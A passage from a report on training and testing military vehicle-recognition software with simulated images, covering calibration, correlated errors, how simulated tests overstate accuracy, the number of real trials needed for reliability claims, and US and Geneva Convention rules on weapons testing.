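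The training set included that SUV, so including civilian vehicles is not enough if their surfaces look wrong. Adding too many can also cause errors. When Snel and colleagues inserted extra vans into drone images, their detector mistook three times as many cars for vans. In RarePlanes, a detector trained on simulated airports reported snow patches and airport vehicles as aircraft.

The main vehicle experiments provide little evidence about the effects of the other omissions. The tests on SAMPLE, on TNO's web photographs and on the French simulators did not measure how often software trained on simulated images mistakes ambulances, wrecked tanks or people near a target for targets. AFRL's out-of-library test did measure responses to unknown vehicles, but these were other MSTAR types, not ordinary traffic.

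Real image collections have gaps too. Stein and colleagues trained a detector on photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles, and it was much worse at recognising camouflaged ones. Training with synthetic camouflage recovered part of the loss. The same method might work for improvised armour, provided the developer has seen it and can draw it.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Recognition software normally gives a confidence score with each answer, which can help an operator decide what to check. The scores are well calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right.

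*AUGCAL* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), from the same laboratory as PASTA, studied models trained on labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones. When the models were wrong about real images, average confidence was 83 per cent for one that labelled every pixel in street scenes and 89 per cent for one that named everyday objects. The object model was right 92.5 per cent of the time, but an operator who accepted every answer above 85 per cent confidence would have accepted at least a quarter of its mistakes.

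The street-scene models that adapted better to real images were also more confident when they were wrong. A developer who measured only accuracy would have seen steady improvement and missed this problem.

Temperature scaling, the usual method for correcting a network's confidence, divides its raw scores by a constant chosen to make its confidence match its accuracy. Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose the constant using held-out synthetic images, which need no manual labeling, and the object model became even more overconfident on real images. This is probably because the model is very accurate on synthetic images, so high confidence looks justified there.

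Their theoretical argument shows how a small error in simulation can grow. If ℓ is the calibration error on an image, and *w* is how many times as common that image is in reality as in the simulation, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\ell] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[w^2]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[\ell^2]}$$

where 𝔼 means the average over real or simulated images. If the average of *w*² is 100, a typical calibration error of 1 point in simulation allows an average error of up to 10 points on real images. If some real images could never occur in the simulation, such as tanks under improvised cages, *w* has no finite value and the bound gives no guarantee at all.

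The team's remedy, AugCal, randomly alters the synthetic images using PASTA and adds a penalty when the model's average confidence differs from its accuracy. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 89 to 86 per cent for the object model and stayed at 83 per cent for the street-scene model. AugCal was more useful for ranking answers by confidence. The street-scene model's score for how well low confidence identifies mistakes rose from 46 to 63 out of 100.

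These figures do not show that synthetic training causes the overconfidence. Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that neural networks are routinely overconfident, even without a change from simulated to real images. A fair test would compare their models with models trained on real images, using the same real test set.

The radar evidence on confident misidentification is indirect. In AFRL's out-of-library test, networks trained only on synthetic images were worse at recognising that a vehicle was unknown than networks also trained on measured images, but the test did not measure how confident the networks were when they misidentified a vehicle. Shaya describes his networks' misidentifications as confident but reports no confidence scores.

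### Errors that several systems share

Armed forces can use one system to check another, for example by having a missile's seeker confirm what a drone has found. The check works best when the two systems make different mistakes. If each misses a launcher with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the probability that both miss it is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If each system misses 10 per cent of launchers (*p* = 0.1), both miss the same launcher in 1 per cent of cases when their errors are unrelated, 5.5 per cent when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, and 10 per cent when they always fail together.

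Recognizers trained on images from a common source could be more likely to make the same errors. If two companies buy the same 3D model of a launcher, and the model has the wrong cab, both of their systems may fail on the real one. A shared simulator that leaves out ground reflections, or a shared generative model that gives a vehicle the wrong wheels for its label, could cause the same problem. Access to a similar simulator can also help an adversary find ways to deceive a recognizer.

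All of this is inference, with some support from experiments in which one team built every network. When Flynn and colleagues combined 25 networks trained only on synthetic radar images, accuracy fell, probably because the networks shared many of their mistakes. Combining networks helped once the training set included measured images.

Changing the simulator may not help much if the 3D models stay the same. Adding images from MOCEM to those from Salsa removed only about a tenth of the French team's errors, perhaps because both simulators used the same inaccurate vehicle models.

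Ljungqvist and colleagues also compared how detectors responded in the final part of the network. Two detectors trained on game images had an average similarity of about 0.6, compared with about 0.3 for a game-trained detector and one trained on real images. But all the detectors had the same design and initial training, and similar responses do not necessarily mean the same mistakes.

Real data can produce shared errors too. All eight of Li's networks relied on the clutter in MSTAR, despite their quite different designs. More than 100 Ukrainian firms now train on the same government platform, and any gap in its footage could affect many of their products. How widely such errors spread depends on how many systems use the same source, whether or not its images are simulated.

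### Errors that simulation can remove

Simulated images can also prevent errors by supplying views that a real collection lacks. The real images used to train Mital's detector showed only the fronts and rears of vehicles, and adding simulated side views helped it recognise real vehicles from the side. In the team's SHAP maps, the average contribution of pixels inside the vehicle's box also rose from 39 to 54 per cent, so the simulated images seem to have reduced the detector's reliance on the background.

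The potential benefit is larger for radar because recognition depends heavily on viewing angle. In Shaya's tests, accuracy fell steeply as the difference in elevation between the training and test images grew.

Spreading the same number of images over more elevations did not help. At a test elevation of 45 degrees, networks trained only at 30 degrees scored 71 per cent, while those trained at both 15 and 30 degrees scored 64 per cent, because they had fewer images from 30 degrees, the more useful angle. A developer using measured data has to make this trade-off, but one with a fast simulator can produce a full set of images at every elevation.

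Shaya suggests that simulated images could fill the gaps in a radar library, but says they would need their own checks. He also proposes a precaution that requires no new images. The software would compare the radar's elevation with that of the nearest training image of each vehicle type, and refer the decision to an analyst when the difference is large.

If a developer fills gaps in the training data by simulating only the enemy vehicles at steep angles, a network may learn to tell them from friendly vehicles by the look of the simulation. Simulating the friendly vehicles at those angles too should make that cue less useful.

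## Simulated images as evidence that a system works

A shortage of real images makes a system hard to test as well as train, so developers may want to use simulated images for both. Testing on simulated images can hide failures, because the simulator's errors appear in both the training and test images. In the August 2026 Salsa study, the French team's radar networks correctly identified 93.6 per cent of vehicles in simulated test images but only 87 per cent in measured ones. Simulated tests seem better for comparing detectors than for predicting how often one will fail. They also can't replace the hundreds of real trials needed to support a claim of high reliability.

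### Why a shared simulator hides failures

Suppose a simulator has no trees, but a fifth of the vehicles in the field stand under them. A network trained on its images misidentifies 5 per cent of vehicles in the open and 60 per cent of those under trees. Its error rate in the field, in per cent, is

$$0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 60 = 16$$

A test on images from the same simulator gives 5. Adding more simulated test images only makes the 5 more precise.

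Wrong details in simulated images can lead the developer to pick the wrong network. If the 3D model of a tank has the wrong turret, a network that relies on the turret may score higher in the simulated test than one that ignores it, but do worse on the real tank.

*Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) shows that training a model on one part of a dataset produced by a generative model and testing it on another part overestimates performance on real data. When the generator memorises quirks of its own training data, the model trained on its output learns them, and the test data contains them too. The overestimate was smaller when the test data came from a separately trained generator.

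A radar developer could do the equivalent by training on images from MOCEM and testing on images from Salsa, preferably made with a second set of 3D models. This would still miss any errors the two sets of models share, for example because both suppliers worked from the same few photographs.

### The Salsa networks on simulated and measured images

The Korean game-engine experiment reported 99.2 on synthetic images and a very low score on real ones, but the two scores may use different metrics. The Salsa study allows a cleaner comparison because the researchers matched their simulated test to the measured one. They simulated a counterpart of each of the 3,203 measured MSTAR test images, from the same angles and on nine kinds of ground. They generated new ground surfaces, so the networks had not seen these particular bumps in training. They also made adversarial changes to the images, much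 as their training method does, to imitate the difference between simulation and reality.

The table gives the accuracy of networks trained on all nine kinds of ground, as reported in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*.

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated, easiest ground (moderately rough bare soil) | 94.9% |
| Simulated, average of nine grounds | 93.6% |
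| Simulated, hardest ground (extremely rough) | 91.7% |
| Measured | 87% |

The average error rate was 6.4 per cent on simulated images and 13 per cent on measured images, so a developer with only the simulated test would have expected about half the true number of mistakes. Even on the hardest simulated ground, the score was almost five points too high.

The researchers describe new ground and new angles for the simulated test, but no new 3D models. They probably reused the training models, in which case any wrong turret or missing bumper would appear in both the training and the simulated test images. The measured images also include variants of the T-72 and BMP-2, and a single 3D model of each type cannot represent them all.

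The adversarial changes did not make up the difference, perhaps because the networks had already been trained to resist them. Experimenters also choose how strong to make the changes. Stronger ones could have lowered the simulated score to 87 per cent or to 50, and only measured images could show which strength was realistic.

The simulated test did correctly show that the networks are sensitive to a change of ground. Networks trained on one kind of ground scored 93.0 per cent on new samples of the same kind and 3.7 points lower on other kinds. The drop on measured images was similar, at about four points. Such a comparison can be accurate even when the simulator is faulty, because a wrong turret affects both scores and much of its effect cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

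The simulated test may still have exaggerated the benefit of varied training. In simulation, networks trained on all nine surfaces beat those trained on one by about 3.8 points, averaged over all combinations of training and test ground. On the measured images, the advantage was about 1.6 points. But those images apparently come from a single field, so they cannot show how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

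### Simulated tests of detectors trained on real photographs

Hofmeijer and colleagues make a good case for simulated tests. A developer can change one factor, such as blur, light or weather, and keep everything else the same, so any change in the score must come from that factor. Real recordings rarely allow this. Night footage, for example, may differ from day footage in traffic as well as light.

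Simulation can also cover scenes that are too rare or dangerous to stage. A developer can place simulated civilians beside an armoured vehicle at any distance and in any weather. Hofmeijer and colleagues add that researchers have studied synthetic images much less for testing than for training, and that conclusions from such tests depend on how well the simulation represents reality.

*The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition* (Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues, 2024) evaluated two sizes of the YOLOv8 detector on real and simulated road scenes containing cars, trucks and buses. Both detectors had trained on the everyday photographs in COCO, with no extra training on simulated roads. The experiment therefore avoids the problem of training and testing in the same simulator, and tests only whether a simulated road is as difficult as the real one.

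Five scenes came from KITTI, a collection of German driving videos, and from a published set of simulated copies. For the other four, the TNO team used the Unity game engine to rebuild a junction in Eindhoven and matched the light and weather of real videos. The table gives average precision on a scale from 0 to 100, at a lenient overlap threshold of 0.25.

| Scene | Small detector, real | Small detector, simulated | Large detector, real | Large detector, simulated |
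|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded city street | 70 | 55 | 75 | 63 |
| City road and busy junction | 36 | 35 | 50 | 50 |
| Busy junction, mostly still camera | 57 | 64 | 63 | 66 |
| Forest road | 82 | 79 | 86 | 88 |
| Motorway | 61 | 50 | 65 | 60 |
| Eindhoven, day | 67 | 55 | 79 | 73 |
| Eindhoven, rainy day | 65 | 54 | 79 | 72 |
| Eindhoven, night | 64 | 36 | 76 | 56 |
| Eindhoven, rainy night | 53 | 38 | 61 | 59 |

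The simulation ranked the two detectors correctly in all nine scenes and identified the easiest and hardest of the KITTI scenes. But its scores were wrong by as much as 28 points, and they were usually too low, whereas those in the Salsa study were too high.

The Eindhoven simulation also gave the wrong reason for the poor results at night. On real images, darkness alone lowered the large detector's score by 3 points, and rain at night lowered it by another 15. In the simulation, darkness lowered the score by 17 points and rain then raised it by 3. Fokkinga and colleagues suggest using simulation to find difficult conditions and then collecting real images of them. Here, that approach would have led a team to film dry nights, even though the detector did worse on real images of rainy nights. The real result is uncertain because it rests on 60 labelled frames per condition, all from one 15-minute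 video.

A detector can also score similarly on real and simulated images while making different mistakes. On the forest road, the large detector scored 86 on real images and 88 on simulated ones, but 41 per cent of its detections on the real images counted as false alarms, compared with 17 per cent in simulation. Some of the false alarms on real images were correct detections of partly hidden cars that the people who labelled KITTI had left unmarked. The simulator's automatic labels, by contrast, included cars that a person could hardly see. A developer comparing real and simulated tests therefore has to check that both follow the same labelling rules.

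The team also looked for a way to check a simulator without labelled real images. They compared how the detector's confidence changed with a vehicle's distance in real and simulated images. For the small detector, the patterns matched on the crowded city street, where the real and simulated scores differed by 15 points, but not on the city road with the busy junction, where the scores differed by one point. A developer relying on this check would have trusted the wrong simulation. Fokkinga and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found a way to validate simulated tests without real data.

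Hofmeijer and colleagues say the study suggests that simulation can reproduce many of the trends in real tests. That is a fair summary of the comparison between the two detectors, but it overstates how well the simulation reproduced the effects of darkness and rain.

### When a simulated test is better than a few real images

A test on very few real images can be misleading too. If software is right with probability *p*, its score on *n* independent images typically misses the true value by

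$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For software that is right 80 per cent of the time, the standard error of measured accuracy is 18 points with five images and 2 points with 400. A simulated test that is wrong by 10 points would be a better guide than five measured images, but much worse than 400. The Salsa team's simulated test overestimated accuracy by 6.6 points, which by the same formula makes it about as good a guide to overall accuracy as 26 independent measured images.

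The best evidence for testing systems with synthetic data comes from medicine and finance. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) estimates how well software works for small groups of people by training a generative model on the real test records and producing more records for those groups. It then compares the estimates with results on a much larger set of real records. For groups defined by two characteristics, such as young women, the accuracy estimates had an average error of 11.90 with synthetic records and 20.29 with the real test records alone. The generator can apply patterns learned from everyone else to a small group, though it adds no new facts about that group.

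They also estimated how well models trained on American cancer patients would work on British ones. They gave the generator some characteristics of the British patients, and it filled in the rest from American data. The estimates were wrong by 2.3 points on average, compared with 25.8 when the team used the American test data unchanged.

These results are encouraging, but they come from tabular data, not images. A similar military case would be a developer who has hundreds of real tank images, only three in snow, and generates more snow scenes. But a developer simulating a launcher that nobody has photographed has no real images to train a generator on. Van Breugel and colleagues also warn that their method may fail when only a handful of real samples exist, which is when an army would need it most.

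A developer can also use real images to correct a simulated score. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025), a theoretical study, describes earlier work that combined a small amount of human data with a large amount of synthetic data to estimate performance. A simple version would start with 100 real images and a simulated copy of each. Suppose the software gets only the simulated copy right in 8 per cent of these pairs, and only the real image right in 2 per cent. The simulated score is then 6 points too high, and the developer can subtract 6 points from the score on a much larger simulated set. If the true accuracy is 80 per cent, the corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 166 real images alone. But a correction measured on vehicles in open fields may be wrong for vehicles under trees.

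### How many real images a claim needs

Suppose a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of such a perfect run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A developer therefore needs about 300 trials without an error to support a claim that the error rate is below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to support a claim that it is below 0.1 per cent. If errors occur, the developer needs more trials.

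| Errors in the test | Trials needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 475 |
| 2 | 630 |
| 5 | 1,050 |

The same calculation applies to false alarms. To claim fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 square kilometres, a developer would have to search 3,000 square kilometres of real countryside without getting any.

Most public test sets are too small to support such claims about individual vehicle types. TNO's test photographs include 21 to 50 of each type. A perfect score on 50 photographs would support only the claim that the error rate is below about 6 per cent, or below about 13 per cent with 21 photographs. Supporting a claim of less than 1 per cent for each of the 15 types in each of four kinds of weather would take 18,000 photographs.

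The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred consecutive video frames of one tank are closer to one trial than to 300. The 3,203 measured MSTAR test images show only 14 individual vehicles, apparently all on the same field. They can support a fairly precise claim about those vehicles on that field. For a claim about unfamiliar fields, the one field counts as a single trial, and even a perfect score would leave an upper bound of 95 per cent on the error rate.

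Simulated trials cost almost nothing, and 300,000 of them without an error would give an upper bound of 0.001 per cent on the error rate. However, that bound applies only to images from the same simulator.

### Official rules on testing

Neither the main American policy on autonomous weapons nor the treaty rule on reviewing new weapons specifies how much of the evidence may come from simulation. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires realistic developmental and operational testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures.

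The directive's statement of policy gives no figure for sufficient confidence and does not mention simulated or synthetic data. A programme that tested its recognition software only on simulated images would struggle to call this realistic operational testing, but one that used a thousand simulated trials for every real one would not clearly break the policy. The directive makes several officials responsible for the details, including the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees standards for realistic testing, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who issues guidance on testing AI in weapons.

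Retraining can require more tests, because the military services must test any change made to a weapon after its initial operational testing. An autonomous weapon that needed senior approval must be reviewed again if its algorithms, targets or intended environment change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Software approved for use in deserts and then retrained on simulated forests would probably need a new review. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it does not cover recognition software on an unarmed surveillance drone, even if commanders use the software's reports to choose targets.

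The American rules may already have changed. According to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the secretary in a letter how the department would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing. Simulated tests would be an obvious way to save time. Outsiders might not learn how much a programme relied on them, because the department has been largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

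Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its directive also provides for legal review. Article 36 does not prescribe a test method or a minimum amount of real data, but a reviewer has to judge whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians where commanders intend to use it. A high score on simulated images is weak evidence that it can.

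UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, published a primer on synthetic data in 2023. It is a research publication that can inform governments but has no authority over what evidence they accept.
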